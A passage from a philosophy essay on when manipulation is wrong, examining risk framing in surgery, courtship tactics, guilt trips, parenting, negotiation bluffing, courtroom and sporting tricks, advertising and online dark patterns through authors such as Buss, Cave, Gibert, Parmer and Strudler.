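In any case, the surgeon can give both figures. Gigerenzer reports that framing effects tend to disappear when people get full information, and Yeo cites evidence against the worry that the order matters. If a leaflet had room for only one figure, she should print whichever gives patients the more accurate idea. That may well be the survival rate, in which case she would use the same words as before, but because they are more accurate. Someone who reads "10 die" as a minimum could imagine anything up to 100 deaths, whereas "90 survive", read the same way, means at most 10 deaths.

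In the ordinary case, where the patient is competent and there's time to talk, the surgeon shouldn't give only the survival figure. She can do nearly all the good she hopes to do by giving both the survival and death figures, explaining what will happen without the operation and saying what she recommends.

Higher stakes alone don't change this. If 95% of patients die within a year without the operation, the surgeon has a much stronger reason to want her patient to agree, but she also has a much better argument to give him.

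Even with an honest surgeon, fewer patients may agree to surgery than if the surgeon misled them. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients agree if they hear only how many people survive, and 70 agree if they also hear how many die. Half of those who refuse die, compared with 10% of those who agree. Hiding the death rate then leads to 18 deaths instead of 22. Four lives are a lot to weigh against a misleading sentence, and someone who thinks manipulation is only pro tanto wrong can't dismiss them by saying that it is wrong. But the comparison assumes that the surgeon's only alternative is to recite both figures. Openly recommending surgery might persuade most of the ten patients who would otherwise agree only when misled. Some of the rest may have their own reasons for refusing, so operating on them isn't simply a benefit. The surgeon also misleads all 100 patients, including the 70 who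 would have agreed anyway.

She may also be wrong about who needs steering. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports a Geneva survey in which doctors judging a new drug were about as susceptible to framing as patients, and people who saw survival, mortality and relative risk together judged most accurately. Her confidence in the operation may partly depend on how the results were framed when she first read them. The temptation to steer is also common. Kusterbeck reports that Aliza Olive and colleagues found nudging in 63 of 70 recorded meetings between doctors and the families of children in intensive care.

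The patient's stated wishes make more difference than the stakes. If he says, "Don't give me numbers, just tell me what you'd do," he has waived his claim to hear the 10%, and the surgeon can recommend the operation without wronging him. If he says that his father died on the operating table and he wants to know the risk, hiding it is close to lying. If he heard both figures last week, chose surgery and is now panicking, she can remind him of the 90%, because she isn't hiding anything and is helping him keep to an informed decision.

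The verdict can also change when the surgeon can't give both figures. Suppose the patient arrives bleeding heavily and has to consent within seconds. If she only has time to say "most people survive this," she may say it, even if she picks those words because they will get him to agree. When he wakes up, she should tell him about the 10% who don't survive.

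## Flirting, charm, guilt trips and parenting

A surgeon can usually avoid manipulating her patient by giving him one more number. Lovers, friends and parents often manipulate each other, and it's harder to say what they should do instead. Noggle remarked in 1996 that a large portion of the wrongs people commonly do to friends and loved ones are forms of manipulation, committed even by people who would never steal from or hit anyone. Cohen doubts that this kind of behaviour is typically bad, citing lovers who try to impress each other and parents who coax stubborn children.

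### Putting on a show

The philosopher Sarah Buss defended some of this behaviour in 2005. She argued that when we ought not to manipulate people, the reason has little to do with the value of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides her argument into two parts. First, manipulators don't take away their targets' ability to choose, and usually rely on them to make a choice. Second, a self-governing person would have no good reason to reject all manipulation, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Buss's main example is romantic love, which often involves manipulation and may require it.

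In *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* (2014), Eric Cave quotes Buss's description of courtship. People hide their "warts" and become unusually lively or unusually grave. They seem fascinated by stories about an eccentric uncle with a talking parrot, though such stories would never have interested them before and never will again. Buss thinks they have little choice, because you can't court someone just by arguing that they ought to love you, and new love is usually too fragile for complete frankness.

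The claim about choice proves little by itself. A widow who hands her savings to a swindler also makes her own choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests in reply that autonomy includes being able to achieve what you have decided to pursue. If so, the swindler reduces the widow's autonomy by giving her false information. Renzo could also accept that manipulators leave people able to choose, since on his account they exploit that ability.

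The claim about what a self-governing person would accept is more interesting. Suppose Ana tells Ben about her uncle's parrot on their first date. Ben is bored, but he leans forward and asks what the parrot can say. If he confesses this five years later, Ana will probably laugh, but she won't if he confesses that he only pretended to want children. Ben's show of interest misled her about whether he enjoyed the story, but it was good evidence that he liked her, which she cared about much more. The lie about children misled her about something she was going to base her life on.

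Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy can reply that the kinds of manipulation an autonomous person would consent to aren't wrong. This seems right about Ben and the parrot, but it doesn't help the pro tanto view. If Ana's likely consent removes the wrong, then nothing counts against what Ben did, as with the surprise party.

Buss's argument also doesn't give Ben general permission to manipulate Ana. A sensible person who would accept some manipulation might still refuse a particular trick, and what she would accept can change. On a first date, Ana expects Ben to be on his best behaviour and makes allowances for it. By the time she is deciding whether to move in with him, she relies much more on her picture of him, so he should have let her see what he is like when he's bored.

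It's also doubtful that love requires manipulation. Cave points out that people can court by honest argument, and he thinks this might even work best for someone with enough well-founded confidence. Such a date would probably be unpleasant, but Ben could ask about something Ana said that does interest him instead of listing his merits or faking an interest in parrots. Buss shows that arguments alone aren't enough for courtship or for removing social friction, but sincere warmth goes beyond argument without being manipulative.

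### Playing it cool and negging

Suppose Ben reads Ana's message within a minute but waits until the next day to reply, so as not to seem too keen. Or suppose he tells her she's brave to wear that colour, hoping that she'll start wanting his approval. In both cases he hides what he's doing and wants her to like him more.

When Ben waits a day, Ana is left unsure about him. She can ask him or make him wait in turn, and for many people this is part of the fun. The remark about the colour is meant to make her unsure about herself, and she needs some confidence in her own judgement to decide whether Ben is worth her time. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that negging may make people more vulnerable to further manipulation.

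If Ana laughs and insults his shoes, the remark has worked as a tease but failed as a neg. We can't tell the two apart by whether the remark is honest, since the colour may really not suit her, or by whether it is rude, since people who like each other often tease.

On the presumptive and combined views, the presumption against manipulation is probably defeated in the case of the one-day wait, because Ana knows that people do this and may well do it herself. That excuse no longer applies if Ben alternates between warmth and coldness for months with someone who is obviously miserable, since she is no longer willingly taking part. It doesn't apply to negging at all. A defender of the neutral view can also condemn negging, because it harms people's confidence, but it's less clear what they should say if the remark has no effect on Ana. She would still have a complaint if she found out what Ben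 was trying to do, and someone with a neutral view would have to explain it as a complaint about attempted harm.

### Going round someone's reasons

Cave is more worried about seduction that bypasses a person's judgement. He starts from a scene in *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. Ross Jeffries, an established pickup artist, demonstrates his technique on a waitress who isn't interested in him. He asks questions that make her remember being attracted to people. Then he links those feelings to certain gestures, touches and objects, and uses these cues during dinner until she is attracted to him.

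In 1957, a market researcher called James Vicary claimed to have increased sales of food and drink in a cinema by flashing messages on the screen too briefly for people to notice. The study was a hoax, and techniques like this almost certainly work much less well than people imagine. But people object to the attempt to manipulate them as well as to the result, and several countries banned subliminal advertising anyway.

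Cave finds it puzzling that Jeffries's seduction is wrong, because it combines two things that aren't wrong on their own. One is trying to change someone's motives, which you do whenever you argue with a friend about what to do. The other is motivating someone without giving them reasons, which foreplay often does.

His answer is a principle he calls *modest motive autonomy*, that we should avoid undermining other people's capacity to add, drop or rearrange their motives by reflecting on them. Jeffries gives the waitress nothing to reflect on. Cave thinks other moral constraints can outweigh this one, but that it counts against Jeffries even if the experience makes the waitress harder to fool in future. So Cave holds a pro tanto view about this one kind of manipulation. In *Sexual liberalism and seduction*, he argues against the view that sex is morally unproblematic as long as nobody uses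 force or fraud or exploits someone's desperate circumstances. He claims some seduction which involves none of these is "prima facie immoral always", and the word "always" suggests he means what Ross meant by "prima facie".

Cave had described a related kind of influence in 2007. He distinguished a person's concerns, which she is conscious of, from her other motives. Suppose you have grudgingly agreed to see a play, and halfway to the theatre you get your companion to turn back by playing on her half-buried compulsion to check the stove. You haven't lied or threatened her, and the motive is her own, but she wouldn't have chosen to let it decide the evening. Flirting can also engage motives that people couldn't name. That raises the same worry if it leads them to act against something they care about, such as staying faithful to a partner, but not if they were hoping to meet somebody anyway.

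These ideas give Cave a reply to Buss. People who put on an act while courting provide real or apparent reasons to like them, so they don't bypass anyone's reasoning or violate modest motive autonomy. But a married man who says he's single also provides an apparent reason. Cave would condemn him for lying, which he treats as a separate wrong. Ben's feigned interest in the parrot is a small deception too, so we can't use Cave's principle to show that it's innocent. If it is innocent, that's because Ana wouldn't mind.

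Cave also admits that his principle misses some cases. In one, Pat desires Sam but isn't sure that they should stay together, and resolves to abstain from sex for a month to get some perspective. One evening Sam turns on the charm, smiling at Pat and touching them at every opportunity. Pat feels aroused, pleads exhaustion and tries to go to bed. Sam takes this as an excuse to help Pat undress, and they have sex. Sam hasn't given Pat a new motive, only strengthened an old one, so modest motive autonomy doesn't condemn the seduction. Noggle's recent account handles this case better, because Pat acts against Pat's own better judgement and Sam has deliberately made that judgement harder to follow.

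Part of what Sam does wrong is ignore a refusal, which would be wrong even without any charm. Suppose instead that Sam comes to dinner in the shirt Pat likes, is wonderful company, and accepts Pat's "good night". This still seems a little unfair if Sam knows about Pat's resolution, though it would be lovely in any other month. Being charming isn't normally manipulative, but it starts to look that way when someone has asked for time to think without being charmed.

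### Help that nobody asked for

In the film *Amélie*, a young woman secretly arranges other people's happiness by engineering a love affair and convincing a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to make up before he died. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a paper about well-meant manipulation, treats her behaviour as "creepy" and argues that it doesn't even benefit people who don't want it. On this view, things like love and pleasure are good for you only if you are willing to have them. If you're still getting over someone, a friend who tricks you into a blissful romance hasn't benefited you. And if you're looking for love but hate being set up, you can refuse to have it come about that way.

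This explains why a surprise party is fine for someone who would welcome it, and why matchmaking often isn't. But the view seems too strong. If Irving's film keeps Tonya away from a violent man, she is safer whether or not she was willing to be tricked. Her unwillingness gives her a complaint against him, but it doesn't show that he did her no good. The paper makes an exception for cases such as depression, where a person's interests have shrunk so far that it may be right to override them. The view needs another exception for toddlers, who benefit from clean teeth even if they fight the toothbrush.

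### Guilt that fits and guilt that doesn't

Sometimes people ought to feel guilty. Suppose your brother forgot your mother's birthday, and you tell him that she kept her phone beside her all day. If this is true, and he feels bad and rings her, you have given him a reason and he has responded to it. You wanted him to feel guilty, but you didn't trick him and you barely pressured him. Janice's father, by contrast, makes her feel guilty about New York when she hasn't done anything wrong.

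Many guilt trips fall in between. You might tell your brother that your mother cried all evening when she was only a bit quiet. He did something wrong, but you're making him feel worse than he should. Or you might mention the birthday six months later, during an argument about who gets the car. He may feel as guilty as he should, but the birthday has nothing to do with the car. Noggle's 1996 definition covers both, the first as a misplaced emotion and the second as misplaced attention.

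Even Janice's father has a point, because he really is worried and she has some reason to spare him the worry. But that's a reason to ring him every evening from her hotel, not to cancel the holiday.

Guilt is useful in close relationships, which may be why it's so easy to exploit. Emotion Researcher's *The Functions of Guilt* cites a 1994 review by the psychologists Baumeister, Stillwell and Heatherton to support the idea that guilt helps people protect their relationships and may have evolved partly for that purpose. It also describes a 1995 study by Baumeister, Reis and Delespaul, who sampled people's experiences during daily life. People felt guilty for about 13% of their waking time, or roughly two hours a day, though the guilt was usually mild. They were most likely to feel it when thinking about themselves in relation to others.

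These findings are about guilt in general, so they don't show that guilt trips are good for relationships. If guilt warns people that they're neglecting someone, undeserved guilt is a false alarm. Someone whose mother often makes him feel guilty without cause may start to ignore guilt he should take seriously.

In Kate Manne's example, Joan makes her relatives feel guilty by giving them extravagant gifts, without ever mentioning guilt. If they visit every fortnight and she expects them every day, they don't deserve to feel guilty. But even if they do neglect her, this is an unfair way of telling them. If she said "You never visit me," they could apologise or point out that they came in March, but they can't dispute a complaint implied by a cashmere coat.

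Manne suggests that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. Joan's relatives have much the same complaint even if we think manipulation takes more intention than this. What Joan admits to herself matters more to how much we should blame her, and it also affects what her relatives should do. If they accuse her of manipulating them, she'll be hurt and honestly deny it, so it's probably better to talk about the visits.

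### A sulk and a habit of sulking

One extravagant gift wouldn't make Joan a manipulative person. Marcia Baron (2003), in *Manipulativeness*, examines the character trait instead of single acts, using Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, manipulative people go too far in trying to influence others, whether by doing it too much, in the wrong way, at the wrong time, to the wrong people or for the wrong ends. People with the opposite vice hold back helpful advice or let a drunk guest drive home. So letting a drunk friend drive home because you have scruples about influencing people is also a fault.

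Counting manipulative acts can miss how manipulative a person is. Suppose Hansel sulks whenever Gretel chooses a restaurant he dislikes. After a year she stops suggesting those restaurants, and he no longer needs to sulk. He may not have manipulated her this month, but he still gets his way because of his past sulking. A man who sulked for the first time last night and felt silly about it has manipulated his partner more recently, but he is much less manipulative than Hansel.

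Baron's account isn't a definition of manipulation, because someone can go too far in trying to influence another person without manipulating her. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for herself and has made it clear that the arguments are unwelcome.

The account doesn't settle whether manipulation always counts against an act, either. It places virtue at a middle amount of influence, which doesn't imply that a good person manipulates others a moderate amount. You could influence your friends exactly as much as you should without manipulating them at all. Baron is also interested in forms of manipulativeness that some people see as virtuous. An aunt might, for example, prevent every family quarrel with flattery and small fibs. The pro tanto view implies that there is some reason against each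 fib. To judge her character, we'd also want to know whether she can be honest with her family about important things.

### Parents and children

Patricia Greenspan thinks that whether manipulation is wrong depends on the terms of the relationship, and those terms change more between parent and child than in most relationships. Suppose that Cohen's little girl, who gets dressed to show that she is "truly a grown up", is three. She can't yet weigh the comfort of pyjamas against making her family late, so the honest alternative to the trick is to carry her out of the house in tears, which she would probably like less than the race.

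Cave's principle would allow this. He thinks that, for children who can already reason, it condemns only parenting that changes their motives without giving them anything to reflect on. The race gives the girl a reason to get dressed, though a silly one. But a parent who says that the police will take her away if she doesn't eat her peas also gives her an apparent reason. If that threat is much worse than the race, it's because of the lie and the fear.

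As the child grows up, she understands more reasons, and more decisions become hers. At eight, she can understand that her grandmother will be waiting alone at the station, so tricking her instead of explaining would save her parents a minute at most. At fifteen, what she wears is mostly her own business, and telling her that everyone will laugh at her outfit is ordinary manipulation, much as it would be between adults.

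Children can understand a decision before they are entitled to make it. An eight-year-old may understand why she needs a vaccination, and her parents may still insist on it if she refuses. But being allowed to overrule her doesn't mean that they may trick her. If they tell her she has to have it, she can argue, cry and hold it against them. If they say they're taking her for ice cream and drive to the clinic, she can't do any of this until she sees the needle. So when children are old enough to understand an honest "no", a parent's authority is often a reason not to manipulate them, because the parent can overrule them openly instead.

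Childhood also makes some manipulation worse. A small child gets most of her beliefs about the world from her parents and can rarely check them. A father who says "I'm leaving without you" in a supermarket relies on his daughter not knowing whether he means it, and on what is probably her worst fear. Her judgement is immature, which weakens any complaint that he is interfering with her decisions. But she depends on him completely, which gives her a different complaint that older children and adults don't have to the same degree.

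It is hard to learn whether such lies do lasting damage by asking adults about their childhoods. Suppose a survey found that people who remember their parents lying to them more often are also more anxious or tell more lies themselves. The parents' lies might be the cause, but anxious people might also remember more lies, parents and children might share a temperament, or parents might lie more to children who are already difficult. Following families from the start would solve the problem with memory but not the others. An experiment that randomly chose which children an adult lies to could solve those, but nobody could decently run one for ten years with frightening lies. The case against the supermarket threat shouldn't depend on such evidence, because frightening a child with a lie when you could just pick her up is bad enough.

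Children manipulate their parents too, sometimes when they are too young to have the complicated intentions that some definitions of manipulation require. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that they often do it because they have no equally effective way to get what they want. There's little point in blaming a four-year-old for this, but her parents can make other methods work better. They teach her to whine if whining gets her a biscuit and asking politely never does.

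## Negotiation, sport, the courtroom and advertising

Basketball players, trial lawyers and people haggling over a car often say they are following agreed rules that allow some trickery. In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Gibert (2023) argues that their tricks aren't even pro tanto wrong, and concludes from such cases that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation.

### Four tricks that seem harmless

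Gibert asks what makes manipulation wrong when it is wrong, leaving aside its other bad effects. Most philosophers answer by describing what the manipulator does to the target's reasoning. She calls this the Reasoning View, which has two versions.

One view is that manipulation is wrong because it influences reasoning non-rationally. Gibert replies that nobody has drawn a convincing line between rational and non-rational influence, and that most attempts would make far too much influence wrong. A shop that hires attractive staff to increase its sales presumably influences its customers non-rationally, but she doesn't think it wrongs them.

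On the other version, manipulation is wrong because it makes the target's reasoning worse. Against this, Gibert offers cases like the following, which Parmer retells:

- A saleswoman takes a customer to the suits before she shows him the sweaters and ties. After seeing what the suits cost, he pays more for a sweater than he would have paid if he had looked at the sweaters first.
- A woman negotiating a business deal showers the man across the table with reverential praise, to play on his ego.
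- A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe, so that he'll take risks and play badly.
- A lawyer chooses an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, to win over the jury.

Gibert chooses cases in which the target suffers no substantial harm and the manipulator infringes none of the other rights we normally think people have. If making someone's reasoning worse were always a reason against an act, these acts should still seem slightly wrong. She thinks they don't. In place of the Reasoning View she proposes the *Reductive View*, on which manipulation is wrong if, only if, and because it does two things:

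- it influences the target's practical reasoning, though not by giving additional reasons, and
- it does so in a way that infringes one or more of the target's other rights, specifically rights against interference.

The word "other" means that a right not to be manipulated doesn't count. Gibert also denies that the rights she has in mind are rights against being prevented from acting autonomously. For example, you have a right that strangers not stroke your hair, although their doing so doesn't stop you from running your own life.

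The sweater case is persuasive partly because so little money is involved. Suppose an estate agent uses the same trick, showing a couple two absurdly overpriced houses before the one he wants to sell, and they pay £20,000 more than they otherwise would have. Few people would call this innocent. But Gibert can't explain why it's wrong by pointing to the £20,000 alone. On the Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only if it infringes a right, and a rival bidder could have cost the couple just as much without infringing any. She has to find a right that the estate agent infringes and the saleswoman doesn't, or say that neither does anything wrong.

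### Are they really innocent?

Parmer thinks that if these cases work, they threaten more views than Gibert says. Gibert uses them to show that the wrong of manipulation isn't "basic", meaning that we can't explain it without mentioning some moral fact. But someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect people as equals already explains the wrong by a moral failing. They agree that it isn't basic, yet the cases threaten their view just as much, because the cases challenge the claim that manipulation is wrong by default.

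Parmer defends this claim partly by questioning Gibert's intuitions. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should look for an agreement that suits them both, without bluffing or misleading each other. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to mislead the jury, and the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly make false statements in court. Officials can penalise "unsportsmanlike conduct" in American football and faking an injury in rugby. The international chess federation's laws forbid players to distract or annoy their opponents, so in official games an arbiter could sanction a player who picks her teeth to distract her opponent, though Gibert says nobody could.

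Still, these rules don't show much about flattery or sweaters. Parmer admits that the debates in professional ethics are mostly about deception. Some of the rules also protect people other than the opponent. A rugby player who fakes an injury, for example, is trying to fool the referee. No football association has banned the feint. Officials who ban some tricks and allow others presumably see a moral difference between them, or at least a difference in how the tricks affect the game. So Parmer has made it doubtful that every case on Gibert's list is innocent, but Gibert needs only one innocent case.

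Parmer also objects that people complain about manipulation as such all the time. If Gibert is right, such a complaint "will never truly stick". It either turns into a different complaint, such as that someone lied, or it fails, and Gibert needs to explain why so many people make this mistake.

Her possible explanation is that "manipulation" is a label for a range of wrongs, as "backstabbing" is. When people say that a colleague stabbed them in the back, they mean that he repeated a secret or took credit for their work. Their complaint is legitimate, but backstabbing is not a separate wrong in addition to these.

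But this works only if there is always some other wrong for the label to refer to. To explain what is wrong when Molly puts Tom off Sue with a true remark about tall men, Gibert appeals to Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert gives no general theory of which rights we have, and that it will be very hard to describe a right that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

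The saleswoman is a hard case because, like Molly, she presents only true information but arranges it to leave someone with a wrong impression. If Molly infringes Tom's right, the saleswoman seems to infringe her customer's. The footballer's feint is also a problem, since he misleads the defender on purpose. Gibert presumably has to say that players give up their right not to be misled on the pitch. Yet she finds it mysterious when other philosophers say that players give up a right not to be manipulated.

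Some manipulation may also violate no other right. Suppose that whenever Sue's name comes up, Molly finds a reason to mention Tom's divorce, until he feels too gloomy to ask anyone out. Everything she says is true and Tom forms no false beliefs, but most people would still think she had treated him badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Gibert must show that every clearly wrongful case of manipulation violates some right, and that we have independent reason to believe in each of these rights. We have no such reason to believe in a right not to have one's divorce brought up.

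Renzo, who has also criticised the Reductive View, can more easily explain why Molly acts wrongly. On his account, she uses Tom's own capacity to think and decide to lead him away from Sue, which is wrong whether or not it infringes any other right. He therefore doesn't need to identify a new right for each new form of manipulation. But he still has to explain the footballer's feint.

### Permission from the rules

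Parmer argues that even if all four tricks are permissible, manipulation can still be wrong by default, provided that people in certain activities are following a convention that exempts them, as boxers are.

Parmer thinks a convention must be justified by some good that the people involved share. In games this is the pleasure and artistry that the rules make possible. For law, he borrows an argument from people who think that lawyers shouldn't have to reveal evidence that damages their own case. If they had to, they would have a reason not to look too hard for evidence. If both sides may keep quiet about what they find, both will investigate more thoroughly, and the court will hear more evidence overall. Parmer presents this as the right kind of argument, without saying that it is correct.

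Gibert objects that conventions would give oddly selective permission. She thinks you may flatter a man to get a better deal from him, but you may not dredge up sensitive information about him so that he feels too ashamed to bargain well. If he had permitted others to worsen his reasoning, both tactics would be fine. So he must have permitted only tactics that don't infringe his other rights, and she doesn't see how sitting down to negotiate could mean anything so specific.

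Parmer replies that permission always works like this. If you invite a guest into your house and he breaks down a door, you can complain about the door but not about trespassing. Similarly, the ashamed negotiator can complain that someone invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him.

This reply is good, but privacy can't explain every case. Suppose that the man's son is on trial, the newspapers are full of it, and the other negotiator keeps mentioning the trial to rattle him. She hasn't revealed anything, but what she does still seems much worse than flattery. If so, the convention doesn't permit every kind of manipulation, even when we consider it only as manipulation, just as boxers agree to punches above the belt but not below it. We therefore have to look at a convention's details to say what it permits, and Parmer accepts that philosophers have yet to describe them. He also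 thinks that people who argue about trash talk or aggressive lawyers are really arguing about which conventions we should have.

The charming expert witness doesn't fit this explanation well, because the lawyer's target is the jury. The opposing lawyer has joined a contest and can look for a charming expert of her own. But jurors take part because courts summon them, and they have no opportunity to trick anyone back. The lawyers can't consent to manipulation on the jurors' behalf.

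If the lawyer's choice is permissible, it must be for another reason. Perhaps the expert is right, and the jurors will understand him more easily if they like him. In that case the lawyer may not be manipulating them. If instead she knows that the expert's science is weak and hopes that his charm will hide it, she makes a mistaken verdict more likely, and accurate verdicts were supposed to be the justification for letting lawyers fight so hard.

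### Is business a game?

In his 1968 essay "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", Albert Carr defended bluffing in business by comparing it to poker. According to Strudler's (2023) reconstruction in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, the basic argument is that negotiation is a game, its rules allow lying, and whoever plays it consents to the rules. Most philosophers who have discussed Carr's essay reject its main ideas. It is unclear which lies Carr meant to defend, so later writers have concentrated on lies about a negotiator's *reservation price*, the worst price the negotiator would accept.

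These lies might be special because they can change how two people divide the benefit of a deal while still leaving both better off. Suppose a man would sell his car for anything over £4,000 and a woman would pay up to £5,000, so any price in between benefits both. If he lies and says he can't go below £4,700, and she pays it, she gets a smaller share of the gain but is still £300 better off than if she had walked away. Now suppose he tells her that the car has never been in an accident, when it has, and that she would have valued a repaired car at only £2,500. If she pays £4,500, she is £2,000 worse off than if she had walked away.

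Strudler discusses Charles Sherwood's objection that people can't be consenting to lies in a negotiation. Sherwood says tacit consent can always be made explicit without spoiling anything. Customers in a restaurant tacitly agree to pay, and it would be odd but harmless for a suspicious owner to make them sign something. But if negotiators announced that they consented to each other's lies, almost nothing they said afterwards would mean anything.

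Strudler's counterexample is a party game called Liar, Liar, in which players score points by telling convincing lies about their own lives. Everyone who plays agrees to hear lies, and the lies can still convince them. Korsgaard's argument that nobody can agree to a false promise applies only to particular lies. You can agree that one of the things I tell you in the next five minutes will be false, and I can still fool you, because you don't know which one.

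So people could consent to lies in business, but Strudler doubts that they do. Someone who accepts a lift from a friend who sometimes drives drunk has not consented to the drunk driving. Similarly, people who hate being lied to by car dealers may put up with the lies because they need a car, without consenting to them.

Strudler replaces consent with *assumption of risk*. Imagine that Paolo, who disapproves of lying, joins a poker game after announcing that he doesn't consent to any bluffing. The other players laugh and deal him in. He hasn't consented, but if they bluff he has no complaint. According to Strudler, this is because the case meets two conditions. Paolo knowingly and voluntarily exposed himself to the risk, and it is fair for the others to impose it on him, since they shouldn't have to change their game for his sake.

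The case for bluffing has to rest mostly on fairness, because people can be wronged even when they knowingly take a risk. Someone who takes a short cut through a park she knows is full of muggers is still wronged if they mug her. Strudler argues that lies about reservation prices are fair because they solve a problem that both sides have. If the car's owner admits he would take £4,000 and the buyer keeps quiet about her limit, she can offer £4,010 and keep nearly all of the benefit, so neither can safely be honest first. If each exaggerates a little and gives way gradually, both learn roughly what they need to know without exposing themselves to this.

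On this account, it isn't fair to lie to people who don't know what to expect. Lies about what is being sold, like the one about the accident, are usually unfair too.

Strudler's own example shows how easily the solution can fail. In Madrid, he asked a taxi driver to move about ten boxes from his hotel to his new apartment. The driver feigned shock and said there were far too many. Strudler offered to pay extra, but the driver kept shaking his head, so Strudler paid the fare on the meter and rented a car. The driver, who had expected him to haggle, left cursing.

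Strudler thinks the driver did nothing wrong, because the lie was a dramatic way of saying that the trip would be expensive. But Strudler didn't know the local custom, so on his own theory it's doubtful that he had assumed the risk. The driver could also have protected himself by saying, "That's a lot of boxes. What will you pay me?" This wouldn't have revealed his lowest price, and he would probably have got the job. If refusing to reveal a price usually works as well as lying about it, the need to avoid being exploited doesn't justify lying.

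This defence doesn't cover the flattery in Gibert's example, because negotiators can keep their own limits secret without praising the other side. If flattery is permissible in business, it may be because most adults discount compliments from people who want something from them, so flattery has very little effect.

### An audience that hasn't joined anything

Advertisers can't easily say that they are playing a game, because someone watching a football match on television hasn't agreed to bargain with the brewery that advertises during it. He can't bluff back, and he can avoid the advertisements only by missing some of the match. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who compared consumers to a man "assailed by demons" that gave him a passion sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for orange squash.

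Advertisements that accurately describe a product are the least suspicious, though an advertiser can still manipulate people by choosing which facts to mention. Most of the dispute is about advertisements that persuade in other ways, such as those that linked Marlboro cigarettes with a healthy-looking cowboy.

Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertisers very seldom manipulate people or undermine their autonomy. We get most of our desires from the people and culture around us, so a desire that came from outside may still be our own. A man who buys hair dye after seeing an advertisement may be content with his desire to look younger. Arrington also thought controlling someone takes much more than most advertisers attempt. They usually look for people who already want something, such as youth or excitement, and try to associate their product with it.

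Roger Crisp replied in 1987 that a desire you are content with still isn't autonomous if you would reject it once you understood how you came to have it. Suppose a smoker learns that he prefers one brand because its makers spent years photographing it next to cowboys. If he is disgusted and wants to be rid of the preference, the advertisements probably undermined his autonomy. If he doesn't mind, Crisp's test gives no reason to think they did.

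Tom Beauchamp argued in 1984 that advertising can be manipulative. If we judge advertisements by how hard they are to resist, as his later book on informed consent suggests, the same advertisement could manipulate one viewer and leave another unaffected.

These views conflict less than they seem to, because Arrington said that advertising seldom manipulates people, and Crisp and Beauchamp argued that it can. To find out how often it does, we need to know how strongly advertisements affect people. Michael Phillips collected a large body of evidence on this in 1997 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, concluded that some advertising is manipulative but that its critics vastly overestimate its power over consumers.

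Critics of newer technology may be making a similar mistake. One set of ethical guidelines for AI systems that negotiate raises the concern that such systems could influence people unconsciously. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) describes the evidence cited in the guidelines, including a well-known 1996 study of unconscious influences on behaviour, as "surprisingly weak".

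If Phillips is right, advertisers do less harm than Galbraith feared, and the wrong done to each viewer is small. But a weak influence on a huge audience can have a large effect. If 20 million people see an advertisement and it makes one in 2,000 buy something they will regret, that is 10,000 people. A failed attempt to manipulate also matters on accounts like Noggle's (1996), which define manipulation by what the manipulator attempts.

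Advertisers can partly defend themselves by appealing to convention. Adults know that advertisements exist to sell things, and hardly anyone takes a slogan like "the best coffee in the world" literally. But young children don't know what advertisements are for, and adults don't know they are seeing one when a company pays for its product to appear in a film that doesn't disclose the payment.

### Dark patterns

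Online sellers don't only advertise, they also design the pages on which customers make their choices. *Dark patterns* are interfaces built to steer users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, for example by hiding a fee, phrasing a question confusingly or making it tedious to say no. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) holds that online manipulation must be covert. Some dark patterns meet this condition, but a customer who has to click through five screens to cancel a subscription can see what the company is doing.

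In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz tested how well dark patterns work. They asked a large sample of American adults about privacy, then offered them a dubious data protection plan and led them to believe they would have to pay for it. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns, such as an accept button labelled "recommended" and no equally simple button for declining. A third group met more aggressive obstacles if they tried to decline, including several screens of information they had to wait through.

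| Version | Share who accepted the plan |
|---|---|
| Plain choice | 11.3% |
| Mild dark patterns | 25.8% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 41.9% |

If roughly 11.3% of people wanted the plan, then more than half of those who accepted it under the mild patterns, and nearly three quarters under the aggressive ones, would have declined it if given a plain choice. When Luguri and Strahilevitz charged more for the plan, it made almost no difference to how many people accepted, which suggests that many of them weren't weighing up the plan at all.

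Unlike the aggressive patterns, the mild ones didn't make people angry, so companies can't judge from complaints whether they are manipulating their customers. For the same reason, a mild pattern may be more profitable in the long run. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild patterns.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual techniques. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining worked best. Messages telling people to act immediately didn't increase sales, although websites often use them.

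*Dark Patterns and Online Consumer Vulnerability* (2023), a later experiment by Amit Zac, Ariel Ezrachi and colleagues, also found that dark patterns work, but found only weak evidence that income, education or age makes much difference. It's therefore unclear whether less educated people are at special risk. Dark patterns were less effective when people had to take an extra step to pay, so they may have less effect on real purchases than on clicks.

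Gibert can condemn most of this. A hidden fee infringes the right not to be misled. Five pointless screens between a customer and declining mislead nobody, but they are a mild version of a salesman standing in the doorway to stop you leaving, which also infringes a right. A button labelled "recommended" is harder for her to condemn. The label isn't exactly false, since the company does recommend the option, and it stops nobody from declining. If using the button is wrong just because people tend to follow recommendations without thinking, then the manipulation seems to be what makes it wrong.

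### When a convention is enough

Poker players and subscription websites both use trickery, but only the websites' users have grounds to complain. Four differences seem to explain this, and together they make a reasonable test of whether a convention can make manipulation permissible.

Poker players know that the rules allow bluffing, though not when someone will bluff. A convention doesn't have to be written down, but the person it is used on has to know it, not only the people who profit from it. Strudler didn't know the convention in Madrid, but the driver could easily have explained it.

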